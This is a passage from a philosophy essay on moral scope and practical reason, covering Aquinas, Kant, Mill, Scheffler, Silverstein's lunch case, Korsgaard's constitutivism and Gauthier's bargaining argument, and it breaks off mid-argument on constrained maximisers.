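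Kant disagrees with Aquinas here, because he thinks that a deliberate choice of fish can be neither good nor bad. But he does not dispute the more modest claim that the choice is open to assessment, since he assessed it himself and found no duty on either side. His condition that both foods agree with the man matters because Kant believed in duties to oneself and might have judged differently if fish made the man ill. His test of whether everybody could act on a maxim also applies to any maxim, including one about what to eat.

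Mill, who had treated prudence and aesthetics as separate from morality, made a similar complaint about Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism. Comte coined the word "altruism" and told people to live for others. According to an article on a University of Sydney website, he extended this to diet and dress, saying people should eat only enough to be able to serve others. In *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), Mill called him a "morality-intoxicated" man who turned every question into a moral one and allowed only moral motives.

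Mill mainly rejected Comte's demand about motives. He had written in his essay on Bentham that every human action has a moral aspect, an aesthetic aspect, and an aspect that concerns how lovable it is. But he thought Comte was wrong to require people to make the standard for judging conduct their only motive. By Mill's standard, whether Ruth may have a second helping depends on the general happiness, but her motive for eating it can simply be hunger.

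Bernard Williams described a case in which moral thinking seems out of place even though the stakes are high. A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A moral philosopher might defend his choice to save her by arguing that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams objected that if the man needs this thought to motivate him, he has "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife. Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" raises a related worry about whole lives.

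Williams's case counts against the scope claim only if calling the rescue permissible implies that the man should have been thinking about its permissibility.

### What is open to assessment and what people must think about

Scheffler finds that assumption implausible. Raz explains Scheffler's alternative in *Human Morality*, a review of Scheffler's book of the same name. Scheffler holds that no voluntary action is in principle immune to moral assessment, but denies that people must think about morality before each one, even a sip of coffee. He lists five ways in which moral considerations can figure in a person's motives. In the least explicit, the person has no moral thoughts at all, but she would not have acted as she did if she had believed it was wrong. And if she had noticed something that seemed to make it impermissible, she would have held back unless further thought gave her reason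 to discount it.

Ruth meets both conditions if she drinks her coffee without a thought but would put the mug down on seeing a colleague's name on it. Williams's husband can meet them while thinking only of his wife. Suppose that as he runs to the water, he sees that she is wearing a life jacket and that the other person is a child who is going under. If he is decent, he will hesitate, although he had not been thinking about what was permissible until then. Kant's diner, by contrast, worries about eating fish when he has noticed nothing that could make it wrong.

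Raz agrees with Scheffler but thinks a difficulty remains. The reply deals with permitted actions, and Raz asks whether it also works for required ones. Suppose parents have a duty to encourage their children to appreciate music. Some do so out of sheer delight in the music and their children's company, and never wonder whether they have a duty to. Raz asks whether their conduct is morally defective.

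It is hard to believe that every choice is a moral choice. But Scheffler's two conditions seem too weak for duties, because they only hold a person back from doing wrong. A father might satisfy both for a year, then lose interest in music and stop, because it never occurred to him that he owed his daughter anything. To be reliable, he must be able to recognise that he has a reason to continue when he no longer enjoys it, though he doesn't need to think about that reason on the evenings when he does.

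Scheffler's position also helps explain why a pervasive morality need not be demanding. Raz suspects that worries about demandingness arose from utilitarianism. If Ruth must always do the most good she can, she does wrong by going to the cinema when other people need the money more. Scheffler would reject that principle rather than say that morality does not apply to how people spend their free time. He thinks that morality applies to Ruth's evening but that its demands are moderate.

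Scheffler's solution is better. If Ruth's free time were exempt from morality, it would be exempt even when her friend rang from the hospital to ask for help. It is much more natural to say that she was entitled to go to the cinema until her friend rang.

### How much depends on the word "moral"

The claim that every deliberate action is good or bad depends a lot on how its defenders use words. Aquinas counts everything contrary to right reason as bad, Dewey finds a moral question wherever one option is better than another, and Anscombe treats "moral" as redundant. The claim nearly follows from any of these usages, although Aquinas still has to show that the virtues cover every end a person might have.

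Under a narrower definition, such as Mill's punishment test, the claim is false. If Ruth thinks it over and buys her aunt the green scarf instead of the blue one her aunt slightly prefers, Dewey seems committed to saying that she made a slightly worse choice morally. By Mill's test she did nothing wrong, but it would be a stretch to say that her choice was therefore morally good.

Scheffler defends the modest version of the scope claim, that no kind of voluntary action is exempt in advance from moral assessment. This version does not depend on a broad use of "moral", since even by Mill's test one can ask whether Ruth deserves punishment over the scarf and answer that she does not. Nor is it trivial, because people do claim exemptions. A manufacturer who has driven a small supplier into bankruptcy may say that it was just business. If the modest version is true, he has to give a further defense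 of what he did to the supplier, though he may still turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Aquinas gives the best argument for the modest version. He points out that an action that is indifferent in kind need not be indifferent in a particular case, because a person can always do it for a good or bad end, or in circumstances that make it good or bad. This holds for tea and straws, and it is hard to think of an exception. Raz's general view, according to Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, is that there is no sharp boundary between moral and non-moral reasons. If so, a rule that exempted purely non-moral matters would also have no clear limits.

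But the modest version does not make all practical reasoning moral reasoning. Haldane allows that people can also evaluate actions as efficient, skilled or timely, and he quotes Aquinas's remark that we call a man a good robber when his methods suit his aim. All of Ruth's choices can be assessed financially too, even if most of them cost her nothing, but that does not mean she is reasoning about money whenever she makes one.

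## Is deciding what to do the same as judging what one ought to do?

Even if every choice can be morally assessed, Ruth may not be assessing anything when she makes one. Defenders of the identity claim think she always is, though not necessarily in moral terms. They hold that working out whether to take the Saturday shift is the same as working out whether she ought to.

The claim has a stronger and a weaker version. According to the stronger, Ruth's judgement that she ought to take the shift is itself her decision to take it. According to the weaker, her deliberation is about what she ought to do and ends when she has an answer, but she may still fail to form the intention to act on it. Silverstein argues against both. He thinks some philosophers come to the identity claim by thinking about action, and others by thinking about judgement.

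### Acting under the guise of the good

Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by remarking that every action seems to aim at some good. Later philosophers call this acting "under the guise of the good", meaning that people see something good in whatever they do. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he had no further purpose for it and could not mention anything desirable about having it, people would struggle to understand him as wanting it at all.

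The philosopher Donald Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of that kind, and later that intending to do something is the same as judging it desirable. Raz argues that people do things because they approve of them, given what they believe about them, and that approving of something means thinking it has some value.

These philosophers want to explain how reasoning can lead to action. Ruth may work out that the bus takes forty minutes and do nothing about it, but if she concludes that she ought to catch the bus, she normally gets her coat. One might infer that practical reasoning moves people to act because it ends in a judgement about what they ought to do.

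The inference has two weak points. First, Raz's argument shows at most that Ruth sees some value in what she does. She sees some value in both the pay and keeping her promise, so she will act under the guise of the good whichever she chooses, even if she thinks she ought to have chosen the other. Second, Silverstein points out that philosophers have explained in other ways how reasoning moves people. Michael Bratman thinks that practical reasoning ends in an intention, a distinct kind of state with its own power to move a person. David Velleman thinks that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do, and that it moves people because they want to make sense of themselves.

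Gary Watson adds an argument about self-control. He thinks that if Ruth's practical reasoning had nothing to do with what she values, we could not tell whether her strongest desire overpowers her will or is her will. Bratman replies that Ruth might have a settled policy of giving money little weight when a friend needs her. When she turns down the shift because of that policy, she is in control of what she does, whether or not she thinks about what she ought to do.

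### Judging as deciding

Hare begins with the observation that moral judgements are there to guide conduct, and Gibbard with the platitude that ethics concerns what to do. If "I ought to help" merely stated a fact, Ruth could accept it and then ask what to do about it, as she could with a fact about the bus. Gibbard thinks the question of what to do would then fall outside ethics. Both conclude that the judgement guides her because it is already an answer to that question.

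Externalists about normative judgement hold that such judgements do not necessarily move the people who make them. Hare and Gibbard object that externalists must then allow for people whose judgements never move them. Silverstein replies that most externalists think it irrational to act against one's own judgement, and that there is a limit to how irrational anyone can be. If a man told us every day what he ought to do and never did it, we would conclude that he did not mean "ought".

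Gibbard can also explain judgements that seem to have nothing to do with deciding. Southwood, in *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"*, points out that people can ask what they ought to have done yesterday, or what somebody else ought to do, but cannot ask themselves whether to do something yesterday. Gibbard treats such judgements as plans for imaginary situations. To think that Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon is to plan not to cross it if one is ever exactly in Caesar's position. But this makes a historian's verdict on Caesar an odd sort of decision, since she knows she will never have to carry it out.

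### Weakness of will

The obvious objection to the identity claim is that people often do what they believe they ought not to do. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. Ruth may know that she ought to go to bed but still start another film. If judging that she ought to go to bed were the same as deciding to go, she would have decided to go.

A defender can resist this objection by redescribing the case. Perhaps Ruth changed her mind when the film began, and for those two hours thought it best to stay up. Perhaps she meant only that other people would tell her to go to bed. Or perhaps she did decide to go to bed, but a compulsion kept her from doing so. J. L. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly, which does not sound like compulsion. But a calm person may have changed her mind, and it is hard to prove that Ruth still held her old opinion at the moment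 she pressed the button.

### Lunch tomorrow

Silverstein's lunch case avoids this difficulty because nobody in it gives in to temptation. On the evening before, he is certain that he ought to eat lunch at home the next day, and thinking about it further would be pointless. But he has not decided to eat at home, or even considered where to eat. He has no plan or expectation, and if someone asked where he was going to have lunch, he would say he did not know. Silverstein asks readers to think of something they are sure they ought to do next year, and to consider whether they have decided to do it.

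People can also decide what to do before they settle what they ought to do. Southwood imagines that he has received a Christmas bonus and intends to buy a car with it. He can still wonder whether he ought to give the money to Oxfam, without reconsidering what to do with it.

Plato's *Protagoras* suggests one reply. Pleasures, like objects, look bigger when they are close, so when Silverstein wonders at lunchtime where to eat, he is really asking again where he ought to eat, and the nearby restaurant may change his answer. No doubt this happens to people, but Silverstein needs only one case in which it does not. To make his own case harder to dismiss, he supposes that he has sworn to his wife, on his grandmother's grave, not to eat out this week. Only a conflicting obligation could then make him reconsider what he ought to do, yet he may still have to decide whether to do it.

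Davidson offers a different reply. He distinguishes a judgement that is conditional on the evidence ("given everything I know, I ought to eat at home") from an unconditional or "all-out" judgement ("I ought to eat at home"), and holds that only the second is an intention. He introduced the distinction to explain weakness of will, in which a person makes the conditional judgement in favour of one act and the all-out judgement in favour of another. He could say that Silverstein has made only the conditional judgement. Silverstein answers that he has made the unconditional one too, since he knows simply that he ought to eat at home. If that were an intention, he would normally be ready to say that he was going to eat at home, and he is not.

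A defender might say that people sometimes intend things without expecting to do them. Someone who resolves in January to run every morning may have little confidence that she will, but she still breaks her resolution if she stays in bed. Silverstein has made no resolution, so if he eats out, he only goes against his opinion. The lunch case therefore seems to refute the stronger version of the identity claim.

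The weaker version survives. Nishi Shah accepts that Silverstein could judge that he ought to eat at home and then intend to eat out. But Shah thinks Silverstein's reasoning ends with the judgement, and that no further reasoning leads from it to an intention. Silverstein objects that this turns deciding into waiting to see whether the judgement produces an intention, as it usually does. He argues that if no reasoning connects the judgement to the intention, nobody could call him irrational for intending to eat out.

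Hambly, in *Practical Deliberation is Normative* (2025), replies that this does not follow if rationality simply requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. Broome calls this requirement "enkrasia", and his account of rationality supports Hambly. It holds that someone who intends an end but not the means she thinks necessary is irrational, and that she becomes more rational if she acquires the missing intention, even through a process she knows nothing about. By the same standard, Silverstein's intention to eat out would be irrational because it clashes with his belief, whether or not he skipped a step of reasoning. Silverstein can still complain that, on Shah's view, deciding does not feel like thinking. That may be true when a decision is hard, but often Ruth has nothing left to think about once she knows what she ought to do.

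### What deliberation is about

Hambly agrees with Silverstein that judging that one ought to do something is not deciding to do it. But he defends the weaker view that deliberating about what to do is deliberating about what one ought to do. Hambly thinks that if Ruth listed everything that bears on whether she ought to take the shift, she would find nothing else that bears on whether to take it, because she treats whatever she weighs as a reason.

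Some philosophers object that people can deliberate by asking what they want, not what they ought to do. Hambly answers that a person can't deliberate by asking just any question. He could not decide between law school and a job in philosophy by asking what Napoleon would do in his position, because the answer would be irrelevant. What he wants is relevant, but it is hard to say what "relevant" means here except that what he wants gives him a reason.

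The two lists do seem to be the same, but the two questions could still differ. Hambly notices that Ruth might give the pay more weight when she asks what to do than when she asks what she ought to do. He finds it mysterious why she would, but needing the money may explain it. Silverstein can also explain why the lists match. If judging what one ought to do is judging where good practical reasoning would lead, the same considerations will bear on both questions.

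They also disagree about what it takes to treat something as a reason. Silverstein thinks that a person can weigh the price of lunch against the pleasure of it without thinking about reasons, just as she can believe that it is raining because she sees wet umbrellas, without thinking that the umbrellas are a reason to believe it. Hambly replies that Silverstein never explains what this weighing would consist of. By the end, Hambly is more confident that deliberation involves weighing what one takes to be reasons than that it is always about what one ought to do. The first claim is more modest and easier to accept, and it is compatible with the lunch case.

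### The aim of practical reasoning

If practical reasoning does not aim at finding out what one ought to do, it must have some other aim, and Velleman argues that "working out what to do" is not enough to specify it. A competitive game needs an object other than winning. If the rules said only that the winner is whoever wins, nobody could play. Similarly, a hunter has to know more about her quarry than that it is her quarry. Someone who deliberates must therefore be looking for a feature that makes one option the thing to do.

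Silverstein concludes that practical reasoning has a substantive aim that we can describe without words like "ought" or "good", just as reasoning about what to believe aims at truth. He does not say what this aim is. Jeremy Bentham would have said pleasure, followers of Thomas Hobbes and David Hume tend to say the satisfaction of one's desires, and Velleman says self-understanding.

Velleman's argument alone does not refute the identity claim. If there are facts about what people ought to do that don't depend on anyone's deliberation, then "what I ought to do" could be the mark that Ruth is looking for. Silverstein uses the lunch case to rule this out. Velleman's argument is a stronger objection to Gibbard's view that what one ought to do just is the thing to do, because on that view looking for one does not help in finding the other.

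Silverstein also needs all deliberation to share a single aim, and the argument may show only that each instance of deliberation has some definite aim. Ruth might look for the cheapest option when she buys a kettle and the kindest when she visits her father. Philosophers who believe that all deliberation has a single aim have tried to derive the norms of action from it, a project known as constitutivism.

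### Reasoning about reasoning

In Silverstein's own account, normative reasoning is reasoning about sound practical reasoning. When he judges that he ought to eat at home, he judges that he would decide to eat at home if he reasoned soundly about where to eat. He can believe this without doing that reasoning, just as a student who has seen the answer key can know the answer to a long division problem without working it out.

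The comparison also explains how such judgements guide people. A student who knows the answer to a problem will check her working if she gets a different one. Similarly, someone who believes that sound reasoning would lead him to stay home will reconsider if he starts heading to a restaurant. If he goes in anyway, he has reached a conclusion he considers unsound, which is why weakness of will feels like a malfunction.

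Sometimes, though, a person's judgement about what they ought to do is wrong. Silverstein describes John, who grew up believing that he ought to shun gay people. At university he gradually begins to treat his gay classmates with respect, and he stops giving any weight to their being gay when he decides how to behave. But he still believes, and says, that he ought to shun them, so he is acting against his own mistaken judgement.

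Silverstein also explains why people need the word "ought". Nearly everyone agrees that beliefs should be true, so if Ruth believes something silly, her brother can simply tell her that it is false. But people disagree about the aim of practical reasoning. By telling her that she ought to turn down the shift, he can recommend this as the result of sound reasoning even if they have different ideas of what such reasoning is for.

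The account would be circular if reasoning soundly meant reasoning as one ought to. Silverstein argued earlier, in *Reducing Reasons* (2016), that soundness is also a descriptive property, which we can specify without normative terms. This is plausible for theoretical reasoning, because we can say which ways of reasoning lead from true premises to true conclusions. For practical reasoning, it depends on the aim that he has left open. Until someone specifies that aim, his account explains the lunch case well but provides no way to check whether a particular "ought" is correct.

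### Parfit, Scanlon and the open question

Parfit and Scanlon also separate judging from deciding, but they do not define one in terms of the other. In their view, Ruth's judgement that she ought to help is a belief about a normative fact, and that fact cannot be reduced to anything non-normative.

Silverstein thinks this leaves a regularity unexplained. People who judge that they ought to do something usually have some inclination to do it, whereas most beliefs do not come with an inclination to act. The British philosopher W. D. Ross said that people act from duty because they want to do their duty, but this does not explain why nearly everyone wants to. Scanlon says that acting on such judgements is part of being a rational agent. Silverstein compares this to explaining why Lake Michigan is clear by saying that we would not call it water otherwise.

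Another externalist, Russ Shafer-Landau, leaves the explanation to biologists and social scientists. Silverstein replies that they could not provide one if the beliefs are about facts that lie outside nature. This seems hasty, because psychologists can explain, without citing any ghosts, why people who believe that a house is haunted stay away from it. Similarly, parents who reward children for doing what they ought to do might produce adults who want to do it, whatever "ought" refers to.

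In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* (2023), Risberg separates the two questions more sharply. He agrees with Parfit that the answer to what one ought to do is a belief, which may be true. But he agrees with Gibbard that the answer to what to do is an intention, and infers that this question has no true answer. On his view, even someone who knew every normative truth could still ask whether to do what she ought to do.

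Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, also argues that normative facts fail to settle practical questions. An example that Risberg takes from Matti Eklund helps explain the argument. A community uses a word, "ought*", much as we use "ought". Its members do what they think they ought* to do, and resent people who don't. But "ought*" applies to different acts than "ought" does. Perhaps Ruth ought to keep her promise but ought* to take the shift. Asking which word she ought to use won't help, since each community can answer in its own favour, so she still has to decide which to follow.

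Silverstein can resist this conclusion. If "ought" refers to the outcome of sound practical reasoning, then Ruth's question does have a correct answer, although she can know it before she has made up her mind. The disagreement comes down to whether a decision can be mistaken in the way an answer to a sum can. Silverstein would have a strong case that it can if he could say what practical reasoning aims at, but without such an account, Risberg's view remains a serious alternative.

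### An "ought" that need not be moral

The identity claim uses "ought" in its general sense, so it could be true without all practical reasoning being moral reasoning. For example, a burglar might conclude that he ought to go in through the back because the front door is visible from the street, and then do so. If the identity claim is true, he was judging what he ought to do when he decided how to get in, but he could have done this without considering whether burglary is wrong.

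The guise of the good is no more demanding. On Anscombe's view in *Intention*, Satan's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", makes sense if he sees some good in choosing evil, such as keeping his will free from submission. So a person can act under the guise of the good while knowing that her act is morally wrong.

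## Does reasoning well about action commit a person to morality?

The burglar who goes in through the back has reasoned competently about how to get in. According to the authority claim, he has still made a mistake in practical reasoning. But his beliefs may be true and his plan may suit his aims perfectly, so defenders of the claim have to explain what the mistake is.

### Kant's imperatives

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a rational being has a will, the ability to act on its own idea of a law. He calls such an idea a principle. Human beings do not always do what reason recommends, so they experience its principles as commands, or imperatives, and express them with the word "ought". A being with a perfectly good will would always follow the same principles, so telling it that it ought to would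 make no sense.

In a hypothetical imperative, an action is good as a means to something a person wants or might want. Some hypothetical imperatives are rules of skill. The rules a doctor follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to kill him are equally good as rules of skill. Others are counsels of prudence, which concern happiness, an end that Kant thinks every human being has. These are less definite because nobody can be certain what will make them happy. Wealth may bring envy, for example, and a long life may be miserable.

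Kant thinks it is easy to explain how such imperatives bind people. Anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within her power, in so far as reason governs what she does. If Ruth is determined to reach her friend's house by nine, and only the eight o'clock bus will get her there in time, it makes no sense for her to refuse to catch it. But if she gives up her aim, the requirement no longer applies. A categorical imperative, by contrast, would require an action whatever her aims were.

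Kant tries to use the idea of a categorical imperative to work out what it would require. To know what a hypothetical imperative requires, we have to know which end it serves. A categorical imperative does not depend on any end, so it can require only that a person's maxim be fit to serve as a law. Kant concludes that there is only one categorical imperative, which is to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law.

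He illustrates the test with a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. The test goes as follows:

1. The man states his maxim: "When I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, although I know I never will."
2. He imagines the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money makes such promises.
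3. He asks whether his plan would work in that world. It would not, because lenders would laugh at the promises instead of believing them.
4. So he cannot consistently will both his plan and the law. The plan depends on people believing promises, and the law would put an end to that.

Kant objects that the man's plan to lie works only if other people do not do the same. He is not arguing that lying has bad effects, and he allows that the lie might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life.

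Some maxims fail the test in another way. A world in which nobody helped anyone else could exist, and Kant even thinks it might be better than one in which people talk about kindness but cheat each other. But nobody can rationally will a world without help, since everyone will sometimes need it.

Ruth's case fits the test less neatly. She made her promise sincerely, and the double pay doesn't depend on anyone believing that promise, so she could still earn it if everyone dropped their promises when offered more money. Kant would probably say that she cannot will such a world because she needs to rely on other people's promises, or that it would contain no real promises for her to break.

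The result also depends on how a person describes her maxim. If Ruth's maxim is to break promises about moving house in months when her rent has gone up, everyone could adopt it without doing much damage to promising. Some harmless maxims also seem to fail. If Ruth shops on Tuesday mornings because the supermarket is empty then, it would be full if everyone did the same. According to an editorial note in the English edition of Kant's *Groundwork*, the test can rule out particular maxims but cannot establish positive duties, apart from the duty to help others. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant derived almost all ethical duties from another formula, which requires people to treat humanity as an end in itself.

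Even a flawless test would show only what a categorical imperative requires if one exists, not that one exists. Kant acknowledges this and leaves open at first whether duty is an empty concept. He thinks no example could settle the question, because someone who seems to keep her word for its own sake may secretly fear disgrace. He therefore postpones his proof to the last section of the book, where he argues that a rational being must think of its will as free, and that a free will is subject to the moral law. Without such a proof, the burglar can agree that his maxim fails the test and still ask why that should matter to him.

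### Hume, Foot and Williams

David Hume would have said that we cannot refute the burglar by reason alone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that we use reason to discover what is true and what causes what, but only desires and feelings, which he called passions, move us to act. He concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In his view, we can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not work, and the burglar has made neither mistake.

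Many of Hume's followers conclude that reason requires people only to take the necessary means to their ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this requirement applies to Ruth whether or not she wants to be consistent, so it is a norm that does not depend on her desires. A Humean who accepts it therefore cannot reject moral norms just because they are independent of desire. Hume himself may have given up the requirement, but a Humean who does so can no longer call anyone irrational for failing to take the means to their ends. This weakens the case against Kant but does not give him the proof he needs.

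Foot made a simpler objection in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). She granted that the moral "ought" applies to people whatever they want. We still say that the burglar ought not to steal even if he does not care about other people's property. But the "ought" of etiquette works the same way. If custom requires a third-person reply to a formal invitation, someone who finds the custom silly still breaks it by replying differently. Few people would infer that she has a reason to follow it, let alone that she is irrational if she doesn't. So a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey it. Foot concluded that a person who rejects morality may be a villain without being inconsistent. She thought that people who care about justice serve it by choice, not because reason compels them to.

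A Kantian has to find something in morality, but not in etiquette, that a person cannot reject without reasoning badly. Saying that morality matters much more than etiquette is not enough, because the burglar denies that morality matters to him.

Bernard Williams thought that reasoning well would not commit everyone to morality. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. These motivations include loyalties, projects and habits of judgement as well as desires. Deliberation can also correct false beliefs, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. Williams's best-known example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, who hates everything about military life. His family tells him that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers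 were soldiers. Williams thought that this is false if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, however much his family wants him to. Similarly, on Williams's view, we can call a man who mistreats his wife cruel and selfish, but he may have no reason to treat her better.

Philosophers often call this view internalism. Silverstein distinguishes it from the internalism of Hare and Gibbard, which is about people's judgements rather than the reasons they have.

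Parfit and Scanlon reject Williams's condition. They think a person can recognise a reason and form a new motive as a result, without any earlier motive that led to it. Wallace and Kiesewetter compare this to belief. People change their beliefs in response to evidence because they are disposed to respond to reasons, and the same disposition might explain how they form intentions.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

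The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepted Williams's condition in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) but denied that it refutes Kant. If sound deliberation by itself could move any rational person to act morally, the burglar would have a moral reason even on Williams's account. That seems right, but the Kantian still has to show that deliberation leads to morality from every starting point.

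Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is the most developed attempt to show this. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need a principle for deciding which desires to act on.
3. They cannot simply take this principle from an outside authority, because they could ask why they should obey it. They must make it a law for themselves.
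4. Which law a person adopts depends on her practical identity, meaning a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
5. She can question any particular identity, but she needs some identity in order to have reasons at all. She has this need because she is human.
6. So whenever she acts for a reason, she relies on the value of her own humanity.
7. She must therefore value the humanity of other people too.

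Suppose that on Thursday evening Ruth feels a strong urge to accept the shift. She stops and asks whether the money is a good enough reason. She thinks of herself as a loyal friend, and feels that she could not live with herself if she left her friend to deal with the sofa alone. Korsgaard takes the phrase "live with herself" literally, because she thinks one part of Ruth makes the law and another part has to live up to it. On this view, an obligation arises when an action would violate an identity that Ruth values.

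The first three steps prove less than Kant hoped, as Korsgaard acknowledges. They show that a free will must have some law, but not whose interests that law must take into account. An egoist has a law that covers his whole life. Even someone who acts on every passing desire treats "I feel like it" as a principle. Korsgaard therefore separates the categorical imperative, which requires people to act on a law, from the moral law, which requires them to act only on maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together. The burglar may well satisfy the categorical imperative in this weak sense.

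The fourth step does not rule him out either. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, responding to Korsgaard's lectures, described a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If obligations come from practical identity, he seems to have an obligation to kill when the code requires it. Korsgaard accepted that in a sense he does, but thought that if he kept reflecting, he would see that he also had to value humanity and would have to give up his code. The argument therefore depends mostly on its last two steps.

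Critics of the sixth step say that the source of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. Hunger makes a sandwich worth having, but nobody has to value hunger. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that to value a person is to treat what matters to her as worth pursuing or respecting. Ruth pursues many things because they matter to her, so she already values herself. This is a good answer, but it implies that valuing oneself is easy and that the burglar does it too.

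The seventh step is harder to defend. If Ruth's humanity gives her reasons, consistency requires her to admit that her friend's humanity gives her friend reasons, but not to treat those reasons as her own. When Ruth plays chess, she can see that her opponent has a good reason to take her queen, but that gives her no reason to help him. Korsgaard raises this objection herself and agrees that it defeats arguments from consistency like those of Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth. She adds that even if such an argument worked, it would show only that Ruth owed it to herself, not to her friend, to treat her friend well.

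Korsgaard argues instead that reasons are not private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there could not be a language only one person could understand, because nothing would count as using its words incorrectly. In her view, a reason is also a kind of law that a person can fail to follow, and whatever lets Ruth bind herself by such a law must also let other people bind her. If someone calls Ruth's name in the street, she cannot hear it as mere noise. If she walks on, she is ignoring the caller, and she will probably feel that she should say she is late for an appointment. Korsgaard concludes that the caller has given Ruth a reason to stop.

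The comparison with language shows at most that other people must be able to understand Ruth's reasons. They could do that without sharing them, as Ruth can with her chess opponent's reasons. It is also unclear how much we can infer from the urge to stop when someone calls. People feel it even when a stranger is trying to sell them something, and Foot could explain it as good manners.

In her later answer, Korsgaard argues that humanity is more like citizenship than like intelligence. Someone who prizes her own intelligence can perhaps be indifferent to other people's. But if Ruth says that she may vote because she is a citizen, she cannot deny that other citizens may vote too. According to Korsgaard, when Ruth treats her aims as worth pursuing, she claims a standing to decide what is valuable. She claims it because she is human, so she must recognise the same standing in everyone else.

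This argument is better because it explains why the ground of Ruth's claim must apply to other people. But a right to vote is a claim on others, since officials must count the ballot. An egoist might make no such claim. He can say that his aims matter to him, and that other people are free to ignore them or get in his way. Korsgaard would reply that nobody can pursue aims on those terms, because people take what is good for them to be good absolutely. Yet the burglar seems able to want the silver without thinking this.

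Even if all seven steps succeed, the argument would show that Ruth has a moral reason to keep her promise, but not that she reasoned badly if she took the shift. Korsgaard notes that the laws that come from a person's humanity do not necessarily override those from her other identities.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is a version of constitutivism, as is Velleman's attempt to derive norms from a single aim of deliberation. Chess shows why the approach is attractive. If someone moves the pieces around with no interest in checkmate, we can tell him that he is not playing chess. He cannot reply that checkmate is just our preference, because it is the object of the game he says he is playing. If action had such an aim, people could not dismiss its norms as Foot's sceptic dismisses etiquette, because doing anything at all would already commit them to those norms.

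Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who says that if nobody counts as an agent without the aim the constitutivist describes, he is happy to be a "shmagent" instead. A shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks that aim. The rules of chess give a person a reason to protect her king only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise bind people only if they have a reason to be agents. Constitutivists have not explained where that reason comes from, so they have not explained all norms in terms of agency.

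Many constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable. A chess player can leave the table, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent, including the shmagent, is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give a person a reason to care about winning it. If a guard forces a prisoner to play chess every day, the prisoner may be right not to care whether he is checkmated.

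Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. Some constitutivists had traced that authority to the inescapability of agency. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) accepts that there may be no reason to be an agent, but denies that this is a problem, because the nature of agency can still give reasons to agents. Similarly, Ruth doesn't need a reason to be a creature that feels pain before pain can give her a reason to take her hand off the stove.

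This seems a good answer to Enoch's demand for a prior reason, but some philosophers think his objection is essentially right, though it needs a different defence. Others have raised new versions of it against constitutivists who claim to explain only some norms, arguing that agency then leaves too much undecided.

Constitutivists who want to derive morality have a further problem, even if Enoch's objection can be answered. The burglar is an agent, so he must have any aim that all agents share. If that aim is something like making sense of himself, he may achieve it very well, since he knows who he is and what he is doing. An aim such as living on terms that everyone could accept would rule out burglary, but it is hard to believe that he has that aim.

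### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, divides the argument into two parts. In the first, Gauthier claims people morally ought to do what they would agree to in a rational and well-informed bargain. In the second, he argues that it is rational to keep such agreements, provided enough other people are willing to do the same. He assumes that a rational person tries to satisfy her own preferences, whatever they are, so Hume's followers have to concede much less to him than to Kant.

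Suppose Ruth agrees to swap her drill for a stranger's sewing machine. They will never deal with each other again. Each has to post a parcel on the same day, and either could send an empty box. If we score the outcomes from 0 to 1, the choice looks like this:

| | Stranger sends the machine | Stranger sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sends the drill | 2/3 each | Ruth 0, stranger 1 |
| Ruth sends an empty box | Ruth 1, stranger 0 | 1/3 each |

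This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the stranger sends the machine, Ruth gets 1 by cheating and 2/3 by keeping the agreement. If the stranger cheats, Ruth gets 1/3 by cheating and nothing by keeping the agreement. Each of them does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So if both do what is best for themselves, they each get 1/3, although they could each have had 2/3 by keeping the agreement.

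Gauthier's solution is to ask what kind of person it is in a person's interest to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. If everyone could see what kind of person everyone else was, constrained maximisers would do better, getting 2/3 when they met each other and 1/3 otherwise, while straightforward maximisers would always get 1/3.

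In real life, people can only partly read each other, so Gauthier introduces three quantities. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates and each person gets 1/3.

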